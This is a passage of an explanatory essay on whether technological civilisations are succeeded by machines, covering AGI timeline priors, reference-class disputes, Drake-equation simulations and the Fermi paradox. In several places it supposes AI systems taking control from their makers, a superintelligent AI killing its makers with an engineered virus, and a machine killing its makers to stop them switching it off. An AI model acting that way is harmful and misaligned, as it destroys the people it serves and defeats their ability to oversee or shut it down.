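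Such a forecaster could treat each of the 64 years up to 2020 as a failed trial. Laplace's rule then gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But Davidson noticed that the rule would also have given a 91 per cent chance of success within the first ten years of research. That figure depends on the length of a trial, a trivial choice that should not affect a forecast. It would have been 99 per cent with one-month trials and 83 per cent with two-year trials.

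He therefore replaced the starting value of one half with a number taken from experience, which he called the first-trial probability. In an example with invented data, if people solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, the first-trial probability for a year of work should be 1/61. For AGI he chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. The central value lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4 per cent.

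The range came from four reference classes, and he considered the argument from each fairly weak. One class consisted of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of completed projects probably makes success look too common, since it leaves out those that never finished.

Davidson also measured trials by research effort, so that a decade in which AI research doubles contains more trials than an earlier one. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 per cent to 8 per cent when he counted researchers' working years, and to 15 per cent when he counted computing power. He then combined several versions and gave a 10 per cent weight to the possibility that AGI could never be built. His central estimate was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other choices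 he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to this model, thinks it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson defends the trials as a convenient way to spread probability over future years and says they need not be literally real. He reports that a different model, in which researchers must complete a sequence of steps, gave similar results after a few decades.

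A more serious problem, which he lists himself and which has become obvious since 2021, is that the model deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are. In its simplest version, with the central value of 1/300, five more years without AGI lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369. But in those years AI systems went from completing paragraphs to leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, which was good reason to raise the estimate.

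The forecast also covers only whether AGI will be built, and only on Earth. A 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 would be compatible with almost any view about what happens to civilisations over 1,000 years.

### The dispute over the outside view

Psychologists use "outside view" for a forecast based on the record of similar cases, and "inside view" for one based on the details of the case itself. The outside view does best when people plan their own work. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they usually finished one day before the deadline. In another experiment, people who had made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people without such plans expected to finish four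 days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average.

This warning seems to apply to the succession claim, which has several steps that each sound reasonable. Adding detail to such a story can make it more convincing but less probable. Hanson adds that people like to use inside views because it lets them show off inside knowledge, and that they usually defend these views by calling the present case exceptional. Investors said internet companies were exceptional in the 1990s. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see."

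Yudkowsky accepts the experiments but denies that they cover cases like AI. A student's next essay resembles the earlier ones about as closely as they resemble one another, so the earlier ones are a good basis for predicting it. A machine that can improve itself differs far more from farming and industry than one essay does from the next. In such cases, each side picks the class that supports what it already believes, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis", and whatever happens, someone will be able to point to a class that it resembles. Hanson can choose farming and industry, taw can choose failed prophecies, and Yudkowsky says he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

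Yudkowsky's *The Outside View’s Domain* (2008) includes an invented dialogue in which Plato argues that life must come from death, since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why a life should be like a night's sleep and not like a candle, which burns down and does not light again. Phaecrinon also asks how engineers could land on the Moon without an earlier landing as a precedent. They succeeded by calculating how the parts would behave.

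Plato gives the good answer that engineers' long record of successful calculation is a reason to trust their calculations about new machines, and that philosophers who speculate about unfamiliar processes have no such record. Phaecrinon admits that an inside view of something new and poorly understood is very uncertain, and claims only that people who disagree about causes can look for evidence that would settle the matter. Plato replies that this makes it easier for them to argue, but does not make their conclusion more reliable.

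The spacecraft comparison therefore supports only the part of the succession claim about building the machines. Engineers can test chips and programs, and they have a good record of predicting how chips will perform. Nobody has a record of predicting what a civilisation will do with machines more capable than its members, and the closest equivalent, long-range social forecasting, has a poor one.

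Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky in the comments narrowed the gap between them. He said that the two views lie on a continuum and that he had never meant to end the discussion. In his opinion, what matters is how well people have tested the concepts they use, and he doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" had much of a track record. Yudkowsky suggested listing the past events without their labels and seeing how much we can still infer from them about the new one. These proposals are compatible. Without its label, the hominin class consists of a few populations that vanished while another spread, for reasons archaeologists still debate. The Intelligence Principle, an inside view, uses a concept with no better record.

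The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust both kinds of forecast as a basis for government policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that putting a number on the risk that AI will destroy humanity makes speculation look more precise than it is. The warning applies even more to civilisations that nobody has seen. But without numbers, a reader cannot tell whether "likely" means 55 or 95 per cent, and giving a wide range avoids false precision.

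### Combining precedents with causes

Davidson proposes listing several reference classes, estimating a rate from each, and weighting the rates by how relevant each class is. The philanthropy researcher Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) did a similar exercise for AI on Earth. His estimates of the probability that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. His estimates of the degree to which AGI would control the resources that people now control ranged from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of about 16 to 26 per cent.

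His results fit the precedents of great apes and mitochondria, which lost control far more often than they died out. But an average of 20 per cent control by machines could mean either a one-in-five chance that they will control everything, or a certainty that they will control a fifth, with no chance of a takeover.

Someone who takes a rate from precedents can then adjust it using evidence about causes. Suppose she starts with a 20 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that machines take over in civilisations able to build them. She then learns that companies which keep people in charge consistently lose ground to those that do not, and judges this three times as likely if takeover is the usual outcome as if it is not. Her odds become 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. The same evidence would raise an estimate of 5/6 (83 per cent), based on the hominins, to 94 per cent, and an estimate of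 1 per cent, based on past inventions, to only 3 per cent, so the two would remain far apart.

Beliefs about causes also help decide which precedents are relevant, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Someone who chooses the hominin class because she believes competition decides such contests should not raise her estimate again because of that belief.

Another method is to estimate the probability of each step separately. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen sets out the probabilities that a reasonable sceptic and a reasonable enthusiast might give to each step, and combines them into an overall range. The table does the same for succession in civilisations that last long enough. The figures are judgements, and reasonable people could choose others.

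| Step | Sceptic | Enthusiast | Grounds for doubt | Grounds for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.5 | 0.95 | No civilisation is known to have done it | Brains show that matter can think, and engineers have centuries |
| Takeover, given construction | 0.1 | 0.8 | Makers choose what to build and may unite to restrain it | Competition rewards delegation, and less capable relatives of humans lost control |
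| Continuation, given both | 0.3 | 0.9 | Machines may stay dependent, as cells depend on mitochondria | Machines that run an economy can learn to maintain themselves |
| All three | 0.015 | 0.68 | | |

The result ranges from 1.5 to 68 per cent. Using the midpoint of each range gives about 20 per cent. An enthusiast who lowered only the probability of takeover, from 0.8 to 0.55, would get a result below one half. But if the same competitive pressure drives all three steps, the sceptic's figures for the last two are probably too low.

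Takeover contributes most to the width of the range, because the enthusiast's figure for it is eight times the sceptic's, compared with three times for continuation and about twice for construction. The precedents are also least alike for this step, since other humans did not make *Homo sapiens* and ordinary inventions could not rule anybody. Evidence about whether people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves would therefore narrow the range more than a longer list of precedents.

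## If artificial civilisations last longer, would most civilisations be artificial?

Machine civilisations could outnumber biological ones even if succession is rare, provided they last much longer. Rees relies on this argument in The Conversation when he calls the biological stage a "brief sliver of time".

### Counting what exists at one moment

Long-lived things make up a larger share of what exists at any given moment than of everything that ever exists. In *Contact Inequality*, Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) compare civilisations to the trees in an old forest. Trees that live for more than 1,000 years might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow there, but 10 per cent of those standing on a given day, because most of the short-lived trees have already died or have yet to sprout.

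The same reasoning applies to the number of civilisations. In *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, Prantzos (2020) explains that in a steady state, when as many civilisations end as begin, the number in existence equals the rate at which they form multiplied by their lifetime. Suppose that one technological civilisation arises in the galaxy each year and that its biological stage lasts 1,000 years. At any moment, 1,000 biological civilisations exist. If 1 per cent of them leave artificial successors, a new machine civilisation appears every hundred years. If each lasts 100 million years, a million exist at once and outnumber the biological ones 1,000 to 1, even though 99 per cent of biological civilisations leave no successors.

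Let s be the share of all technological civilisations that leave successors, L_a the lifetime of the successors and L_b the length of the biological stage. Then

artificial civilisations / biological civilisations = s × L_a / L_b

The table applies this formula to some invented cases, all with a biological stage of 1,000 years.

| Share that leave successors | Successors last | Artificial civilisations for each biological one |
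|---|---|---|
| All | 1 billion years | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 100 million years | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million years | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 0.1 |
| 90% | 100 years | 0.09 |

If successors last 100 million years, they outnumber biological civilisations if more than one civilisation in 100,000 produces them. In the last row, nearly every civilisation produces successors, but biological civilisations outnumber artificial ones eleven to one because the machines soon break down.

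The formula assumes that civilisations have been forming at the same rate for longer than any of them lasts. *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence* (2008) criticises the Drake equation for the same weakness, because it relies on averages and cannot show how its terms change over time. If the first civilisations in the galaxy had appeared only a million years ago, the artificial civilisations in the 1 per cent example would have had time to build up to about 10,000, outnumbering biological ones 10 to 1.

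The example also assumes that every civilisation without successors is gone after 1,000 years. Suppose instead that another 1 per cent of civilisations remain biological and last 100 million years, perhaps because they ban intelligent machines and settle many planets. There would then also be about a million long-lived biological civilisations, and machines would no longer be the majority. The argument therefore works only if machines last longer than biological civilisations do.

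### Dick's one in a million

Dick estimates that only one civilisation in a million is biological. He gets this figure by dividing a thousand years by a billion.

The thousand-year figure comes from his timetable for the transition to machines, although he also says the biological stage lasts "a few thousand years". The billion-year figure comes from his estimate that the oldest civilisations could be billions of years old.

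But the average lifetime could be far shorter than the greatest possible age. Dividing the length of childhood by the age of a town's oldest resident would similarly underestimate the proportion of children in the town. A billion years would be a fair figure if machine civilisations almost never ended and had been appearing steadily for that long, but Dick has no evidence that they last so long.

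Other estimates of L give very different results. Dick reports that Carl Sagan, Frank Drake and others generally put L near a million years, and that even some pessimists allowed 10,000. If a civilisation is biological for its first 1,000 years and artificial for the rest, one in 1,000 would be biological if L is a million years, and one in ten if L is 10,000.

Dick also assumes that practically every civilisation that survives long enough becomes artificial. If only 1 per cent did so and the rest died out after 1,000 years, about one civilisation in 10,000 would be biological. If half of civilisations remained biological and lasted as long as the machines, half of all civilisations would be biological. His figure of one in a million therefore depends on the succession claim and cannot be evidence for it.

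### De Visscher's simulation

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, replaced such single figures with ranges. He is a chemical engineer at Concordia University in Montreal, and he wanted to know whether artificial intelligence would still predominate when almost every factor in the Drake equation is uncertain. His computer program worked as follows:

1. It drew values for the factors that both kinds of intelligence share. Between 1 and 100 stars form each year, 10 to 100 per cent of stars have planets, each star has between 0.1 and 1 habitable planets on average, and intelligence evolves on 0.1 to 100 per cent of planets with life. The share of habitable planets on which life appears had a median of about 13 per cent, but fell below one in 100,000 in a tenth of the draws.
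2. It drew the share of intelligent species that learn to communicate across interstellar space, between 1 and 100 per cent. For the share that build an AI able to do so, the range was 0.01 to 100 per cent.
3. It drew an average lifetime for each kind of intelligence, between 100 years and 10 billion years. The median was a million years for artificial intelligence and 1,000 years for biological intelligence.
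4. It multiplied these values in two Drake equations, one for each kind, to get the expected number of each in the Milky Way.
5. It classified the galaxy as artificial if the expected number of artificial intelligences was above 1, whatever the biological number. If only the biological number was above 1, the galaxy counted as biological, and if neither was, it counted as empty.

De Visscher ran this 100,000 times and repeated the whole calculation several times to check that the results were stable. For the universe, he used the same rule with a threshold of one intelligence per 10 billion galaxies.

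The range for AI in the second step is lower because building an AI is an extra filter. De Visscher had no data on how many species get through it, so he assumed it is as selective as the step from intelligence to interstellar communication. He squared the lower limit of 0.01 to get 0.0001.

In the base case, 48.2 per cent of runs produced an artificial Milky Way, 15.7 per cent a biological one and 36.1 per cent an empty one. For the universe as a whole, 99.52 per cent were artificial. De Visscher then changed the assumptions. He gave biological intelligence the same lifetimes as machines, gave machines a median lifetime of 100 million years, reduced the number of habitable planets to between one per 10,000 stars and one per 100, and set the median chance of life on a habitable planet at about four in a billion billion.

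| Scenario | Milky Way artificial | Milky Way biological | Milky Way empty | Universe artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% | 99.52% |
| Biological intelligence lasts as long as AI | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% | 99.52% |
| AI has a median lifetime of 100 million years | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% | 99.97% |
| Few habitable planets | About 25% | About 13% | About 62% | Almost 98% |
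| Life extremely rare | 3.5% | 1.5% | About 95% | 25% |

These percentages express De Visscher's uncertainty about a single galaxy or universe, not shares of civilisations. In the last scenario, a universe has about a 70 per cent chance of being empty, 25 per cent of being artificial and 5 per cent of being biological, so even there an artificial universe is five times as likely as a biological one.

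### How much comes from the assumptions

The second scenario shows how strongly the classification rule favours machines. Here, biological intelligences are about 100 times as numerous as artificial ones, yet the Milky Way counts as artificial in 48.0 per cent of runs and as biological in only 29.1 per cent. A galaxy with 200 biological civilisations and two artificial ones would count as artificial. The factor of 100 is larger than the stated ranges suggest, since their midpoints, 10 per cent and 1 per cent, differ by only a factor of ten. The program may have used a harsher filter for AI than the paper describes. If so, a milder filter would raise the artificial share.

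The rule also explains much of the base case, in which the median numbers of biological and artificial intelligences in the Milky Way are close (0.46 and 0.68). If galaxies with both kinds counted as biological instead, the results would be roughly reversed, with somewhat under half the runs producing a biological galaxy and perhaps 15 to 20 per cent an artificial one.

For the universe, changing the rule would reverse the result almost completely. In 99 per cent of runs in the base case, the expected number of biological intelligences in the universe is above 30, so counting shared universes as biological would make more than 99 per cent of universes biological. The figure of 99.52 per cent is so high because both kinds of intelligence are likely to exist somewhere in so large a universe, and shared universes count as artificial under the current rule.

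De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that artificial intelligence would spread much faster than its makers. To protect itself from disasters such as nearby stellar explosions, it would jump thousands of light years and then fill in the space between. This is a reason to measure dominance by territory rather than number, but he did not simulate the spread, and he calls this part of his paper speculative. The argument also depends on machines wanting to expand, and Ćirković doubts that they would.

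He also expects artificial intelligences to merge when they meet, because each would gain the other's knowledge. They could then fill the galaxy while their number shrank. If the million machine civilisations in the earlier example merged into one, it would share the galaxy with 1,000 biological civilisations. Almost every civilisation would then be biological, even though machines would hold nearly all the territory.

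A galaxy can also be empty when its expected number of civilisations is slightly above 1. Prantzos points out that an expected number of 0.2 can mean that a civilisation exists for a fifth of the time. If civilisations arise at random and independently, a galaxy with an expected number of 1.1 is empty about a third of the time. This matters less than the rule for shared galaxies, because the numbers in the simulation vary by nearly 20 powers of ten and few are that close to 1.

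More importantly for the succession claim, De Visscher's simulation takes the chance of building AI as an input. His results can show what would follow if between 1 and 100 per cent of communicating species built such machines, but they can't show that the true share lies in that range. His artificial intelligences also need not be successors. They only have to be able to communicate across interstellar space, and in his example a biological species sends one out to prepare planets for settlement. The galaxy would count as artificial even if that machine kept obeying its makers.

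### Would machines last longer?

The simulation assumes median lifetimes of 1,000 years for biological intelligence and a million for machines, and no observation supports any of its lifetimes. Engineers can repair and copy machines, which is a reason to expect machine societies to last, but advanced technology may also give a society new ways to destroy itself. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) considers the possibility that AI brings disaster before a civilisation settles a second planet, and suggests a value of only 100 to 200 years for L. In that case, civilisations might regularly build AI and still leave no lasting machines behind.

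Astronomers can try to put an upper limit on how long civilisations last from the fact that they have found no others. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate that if a technological species arises on every one of a million Earth-like planets, civilisations must last no more than about 5,000 years on average, or others should exist now. If one arises on only one such planet in 20,000, the limit rises to 100 million years. They stress that these are upper limits, not predictions.

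The way lifetimes vary matters as much as their average. Kipping and colleagues assume an exponential distribution, in which a civilisation faces the same risk of ending each year whatever its age. Under this assumption, the civilisations an observer detects last twice as long on average as civilisations in general. This effect is much smaller than the 1,000 to 1 ratio, which requires a separate group of civilisations that last 100,000 times as long as the rest. Kipping and colleagues chose the exponential distribution because it is simple and roughly fits the lifetimes of biological families in the fossil record, but nobody knows whether it fits civilisations.

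Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, tested how much the choice of distribution matters. They studied technosignatures, which are detectable signs of technology such as radio signals, and supposed that the number lasting L years is proportional to

L^(−α)

A larger α makes long-lived signals rarer. If α is 1, as many signals last between 100,000 and a million years as between 100 and 1,000, and nearly all the signals that astronomers detect are very long-lived. De Visscher's distribution of machine lifetimes has the same shape, although he uses it to express uncertainty about the average lifetime. If α is 2, signals that last ten times as long are ten times rarer, which exactly cancels their greater chance of being detected. If α is 3, they are a hundred times rarer, and a detected signal has a 95 per cent chance of lasting less than 20 years.

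Balbi and Grimaldi think high values of α are reasonable for signals that need energy and maintenance, since the amount needed rises with time. They also derive a value above 2 from one version of Lindy's law, in which a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its present age. Another version, which uses the median remaining life instead of the average, requires only an α above 1.

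A high α for machine civilisations would reverse the conclusion of the earlier example. Suppose that successors last at least 1,000 years and that α is 3, which gives them an average lifetime of 2,000 years. If 1 per cent of civilisations leave successors, only 20 machine civilisations exist for every 1,000 biological ones. A few would last for millions of years, but too few to make machine civilisations the majority.

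### Existing and being found

Even if most civilisations are machine civilisations, astronomers may not find one first. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that civilisations whose AI keeps improving itself could quickly replace the technology we know how to detect. Suppose that machine civilisations last 100 million years but are detectable for only the first 100, while biological civilisations are detectable for all of their 1,000 years. In the 1 per cent example, astronomers could detect only one machine civilisation for every 1,000 biological ones, even though machine civilisations would outnumber biological ones 1,000 to 1 overall. A civilisation could remain detectable for longer if it left long-lasting beacons running.

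Brightness can also affect which civilisations we detect more than lifetime does. Giants make up fewer than 1 per cent of stars but about a third of those visible to the naked eye, because they can be seen from much further away. *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (Kipping, 2025) suggests that the first civilisation we detect may likewise be unusually "loud", and perhaps close to its end. A source 10,000 times as bright is visible 100 times as far away, so it can be seen within a volume a million times as large. Astronomers could therefore detect civilisations in such a bright phase about as often as in their quiet phases, even if the bright phase took up only a millionth of their lives. Kipping's example of the brightest signal humanity could produce is a global nuclear war, so the first detection could be of a biological civilisation destroying itself.

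A long-lasting signal need not come from a long-lasting civilisation. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) found in simulations that astronomers are likely to detect only the longest-lasting technosignatures, but they point out that how long a technosignature lasts is almost entirely separable from the age of its makers. An ancient machine orbiting a distant star could be its builders' successor or a monument they left behind.

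### What an encounter would be worth as evidence

The argument from lifetimes therefore supports the claim that if some civilisations leave machine successors that last far longer than biological civilisations and are about as easy to detect, then most of the civilisations we could meet are artificial. If artificial civilisations last 100 million years and biological ones last 1,000, this holds whether 90 per cent of civilisations leave successors or only 1 per cent, so the argument does not support the claim that civilisations tend to produce successors.

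For the same reason, meeting a machine civilisation would do little to settle the dispute. Someone who believes that 90 per cent of civilisations leave successors would put the probability that a randomly chosen civilisation is artificial at 99.999 per cent, while someone who believes that only 1 per cent do would put it at 99.9 per cent. Both would have been almost certain of the result, so neither would have much reason to change their mind.

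Meeting a biological civilisation would be far more informative, because it would be about 90 times as probable if 1 per cent of civilisations left successors as if 90 per cent did. But both people might instead conclude that machine civilisations are short-lived or hard to find.

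## What does the absence of detected civilisations tell us?

Astronomers have listened for radio signals since 1960 and have found no confirmed sign of a technological civilisation beyond the Earth, whether biological or machine. If machine successors were common and spread easily between the stars, the lack of detections would be surprising, so it may be evidence against the claim that civilisations tend to produce them. The strength of this evidence depends on what successors do and on how many civilisations have existed to produce them.

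### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the galaxy's many apparent opportunities for intelligent life and the lack of any evidence of it. Haqq-Misra and Baum note in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that a civilisation capable of interstellar travel could spread through the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, while the galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old. Vidal, Fields and colleagues calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) that a traveller moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

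The Fermi paradox depends on two inferences. If other civilisations exist, some have probably reached us, and if they had, we would probably know. Haqq-Misra and Baum doubt the first inference, because civilisations that grow exponentially may exhaust their resources and collapse before reaching us.

The economist Robin Hanson gave the problem its best-known form in *The Great Filter* (1998), which lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly colonises space. They begin with a suitable star system and run through reproducing molecules, cells, sex, large organisms and tool-using animals to humanity's present stage and finally to colonisation. Since nobody seems to have completed the last step, at least one of the nine must be much harder than it looks. The Great Filter is whatever makes the whole path improbable. Technological civilisations are rare if the hard steps are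 behind us, but if those steps lie ahead, civilisations may be common and almost none goes on to colonise space. Hanson thinks that finding extraterrestrial life would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

Artificial succession would fall between the last two steps on Hanson's list, and it should make colonisation easier. Hanson expected the colonists to be self-reproducing machine intelligences, perhaps weighing less than a kilogram, which he thought possible within a few centuries. He argued that in any society that lets its members compete, some would expand even if others did not want to, as European states kept exploring after imperial China turned away from it. He added that even people who preferred virtual reality to space travel would want more energy for their computers.

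### What astronomers have searched

Searches have ruled out some very conspicuous civilisations but have hardly tested for others. One of the larger radio surveys, by the Breakthrough Listen project, covered 1,327 nearby stars at frequencies from 1.10 to 3.45 gigahertz and found no artificial signal. We can therefore be 95 per cent sure that fewer than about 0.23 per cent of such stars have a transmitter that the survey would have detected, which means one that was powerful, switched on at the time, pointed towards us and transmitting at those frequencies.

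If the galaxy has 100 billion stars, the survey covered only about one in 75 million of them. Suppose the galaxy contains a million machine civilisations, as in an earlier example. If each occupies one star and they are spread at random, the chance that the survey included even one is only about 1.3 per cent.

Infrared telescopes can search for much larger civilisations without relying on signals. Any machine that uses energy gives off heat, so a civilisation that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would make the galaxy glow in the infrared. The G-HAT survey looked for such galaxies in data from NASA's WISE satellite and found no obvious case, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026). None of the about 100,000 galaxies it covered appeared to turn more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. The survey would have missed a civilisation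 that used a thousandth of its galaxy's light.

In our own solar system, Hanson points out, nobody has dismantled Jupiter or rebuilt most of the asteroid belt. Smaller objects would be easier to miss. Lacki (2026) calculates in *Dust to Dust* that the Vera Rubin Observatory's sky survey could detect a flat mirror of only 100 square centimetres as far away as the Sun, if the mirror was not spinning and happened to reflect sunlight towards the Earth. A given mirror has about a five in a million chance of doing so in a single snapshot of the whole sky. Because people have barely begun to search systematically for probes or traces of past visits, Vidal and colleagues reject the conclusion that we are alone.

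### How likely is silence?

The table uses Bayes' theorem to compare how well this silence, meaning the results of the searches so far, supports five hypotheses. Each starts with a probability of 20 per cent. All except the first assume that about a thousand other technological civilisations have arisen in the Milky Way, most of them long ago. The likelihoods are illustrative judgements.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of silence | Probability after silence | Reason for the likelihood |
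|---|---|---|---|
| There are no other civilisations | 1 | 26% | Nobody is there to detect |
| They stay biological | 0.9 | 23% | Searches have covered few stars, though some might have sent visible probes |
| Their successors expand visibly | 0.01 | 0.3% | They have had time to fill the galaxy |
| Their successors are quiet | 0.95 | 25% | Present searches would miss them |
| AI ends both makers and machines | 0.99 | 26% | They last only briefly and leave few traces |

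The absence of detected civilisations nearly rules out visible expansion but barely changes the relative probabilities of the other four hypotheses: that other civilisations never existed, stayed biological, destroyed themselves or left quiet successors. The probability of detecting nothing differs by a factor of at most 1.1 across these four.

How much the absence of detections affects the succession claim depends on how one expects successors to behave. Someone who is sure that other civilisations exist, and who gives the last four rows equal probability, starts with a 50 per cent probability that those civilisations leave successors. The absence of detections lowers this to 34 per cent. It would fall to 10 per cent if she had expected nine in ten successions to lead to visible expansion, and to 48 per cent if she had expected one in ten to do so.

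A formula makes the problem clearer. Let n be the number of other civilisations that have had time to reach us, p the share that produce successors, and v the share of those successors that expand visibly. If civilisations behave independently, and only successors expand, the probability that none has expanded visibly is

(1 − p × v)ⁿ

With a thousand civilisations, this probability is one half when p × v is about one in 1,400. That could happen if every civilisation produces successors and one successor in 1,400 expands, or if only one civilisation in 700 produces successors and half of those expand. Both cases explain silence equally well, but the succession claim is true only in the first.

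The formula also shows why explanations based on behaviour must have almost no exceptions. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) objects that such explanations require all civilisations to behave alike, whereas a single expanding one could fill the galaxy within tens of millions of years. This objection is strong if civilisations choose independently, but weaker if they share a reason to stay at home. For example, star travel might be impossible, or all sufficiently intelligent machines might conclude that it wastes energy. The table gives visible expansion a likelihood of 0.01 rather than zero to allow for an unknown obstacle to travel.

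### AI as the filter

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes that AI is the common obstacle. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, he argues that civilisations develop AI much faster than they learn to live on other planets. Rival groups might first use AI in weapons, and its rapid decisions could start a nuclear war that destroyed people and machines. If a civilisation avoided that, a superintelligent AI might decide that its makers used too much energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus. A species with settlements on several planets could survive such disasters and learn from them, but Garrett expects most of them to come before such settlements exist.

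This is why he puts L at only 100 to 200 years. Using optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, he assumes that one civilisation that sends out radio signals arises in the galaxy every hundred years:

N ≈ 0.01 × L

This gives only one or two civilisations at any moment, which Garrett finds consistent with the failure of radio searches. Much longer lifetimes are also consistent with that failure. If L were 10,000 years, the galaxy would have 100 civilisations, and the chance that any of Breakthrough Listen's 1,327 stars hosted one would be about one in 750,000. The radio results are therefore almost no reason to prefer a lifetime of 200 years to one of 10,000.

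The absence of civilisations that span many stars is stronger evidence for some kind of filter, and Garrett also appeals to it. But the filter would have to stop nearly every civilisation. At his rate of one new civilisation a century, 50 million would have arisen in the past five billion years, and half a million would have survived even if AI destroyed 99 per cent of them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes the same objection to all theories of self-destruction, saying that a 99 per cent rate "would do little to resolve the paradox."

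Another, more specific objection is that a superintelligent AI that killed its makers would still be there. The LessWrong essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly" AI) develops Hanson's remark that this kind of disaster cannot explain the silence "because that should be visible." An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would spread through space as a biological civilisation might, and probably faster. The essay concludes that someone who thinks the Great Filter lies ahead of us should doubt that expanding AI is the main danger, while someone convinced that AI is the main danger should think that civilisations like ours are rare.

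Garrett writes in his paper that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) presents this as the difficulty with his proposal, since searches should also have found the machines.

The objection does not apply to Garrett's nuclear war, which leaves no machines to expand. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, another LessWrong post, suggests that hostile AIs may also break down by themselves, perhaps because their goals contradict one another or change whenever the AIs examine them. But such an AI would have to work well enough to defeat a civilisation and then fail before reaching another star, and this would have to happen almost every time.

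An AI could also have a goal that requires few resources. A machine whose only goal was to keep one internal number as high as possible might kill its makers to stop them from switching it off, and then stay where it was. But it might still expand to get more energy and to defend itself against asteroids.

Some commenters on the LessWrong essay propose that the machines travel too fast for us to see them coming. If they crossed the galaxy at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, they would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from their departure. This could explain why we see no approaching machines, but not why none has arrived in billions of years. The defenders answer that people could not have evolved on a planet that machines had already taken apart, so we could only find ourselves somewhere they had not reached. Accepting this argument would raise the table's figure of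 0.01, but would make it puzzling that we appeared so late.

Machines that died out long ago might leave nothing for astronomers to find. Lacki studied swarms of artificial objects orbiting a star, such as the solar collectors with which a civilisation might capture its star's energy. Unless someone keeps steering the objects apart, they collide at several kilometres a second, and the fragments smash more of them until only dust remains. In a swarm dense enough to cover its star, collisions would begin almost at once if the orbits were disordered. A sparse swarm around a star like the Sun would last about a million years. Lacki wonders whether a civilisation could have filled the Milky Way a billion years ago and vanished without a trace.

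If Garrett is right, the succession claim is false, because almost no machines would continue after their makers.

### Machines that escape notice

Other authors accept that machine civilisations are common and explain why we have not seen them. De Visscher suggests that they are not interested in us, because an artificial intelligence would regard a species like ours as neither a threat nor a useful resource. It would aim its communications precisely, because any signal that leaked towards us would waste energy, and it would spread its activities too thinly for us to see.

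This resembles the zoo hypothesis that extraterrestrials deliberately leave us alone. Its weakness is that one disobedient species could reveal that extraterrestrials exist. De Visscher avoids this problem because the artificial intelligences in his account merge, leaving none that are independent. His explanation depends on these mergers and assumes that a civilisation can occupy the galaxy without visibly changing it. Machines from different planets would have to meet before merging, and any that built on a large scale in the meantime could be visible.

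Garrett's more recent work estimates how quickly civilisations might abandon the technology we know how to detect. *Blink and you'll miss it* and Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, describe a civilisation's level of technology as a number K that grows exponentially from a starting value K₀:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(αt)

Here t is time in years and α is the growth rate per year. Our instruments can detect only technology between a lower level K_min, below which signals are too weak, and an upper level K_max, above which the civilisation uses methods we don't know how to look for. The time it takes to pass from one to the other is the detection window:

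τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

Garrett assumes that the upper level is a million times the lower one. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so the window is about 14 divided by the growth rate, or the time technology takes to double about 20 times.

| Time for technology to double | Growth rate α per year | Detection window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years, as before industry | 0.007 | About 2,000 years |
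| 25 years, as in the late twentieth century | 0.03 | About 500 years |
| 5 years, as in the early AI era | 0.14 | About 100 years |
| Less than a year, with self-improving machines | 1 or more | Less than 20 years |

The exact range of detectable technology has little effect on the length of the windows. If K_max were ten billion times K_min, they would be only about two thirds longer. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation a century, about one civilisation would be detectable at a time if the window lasted 100 years, and usually none if it lasted 20. Slowly advancing civilisations would be easiest to find because they stay in the window longest.

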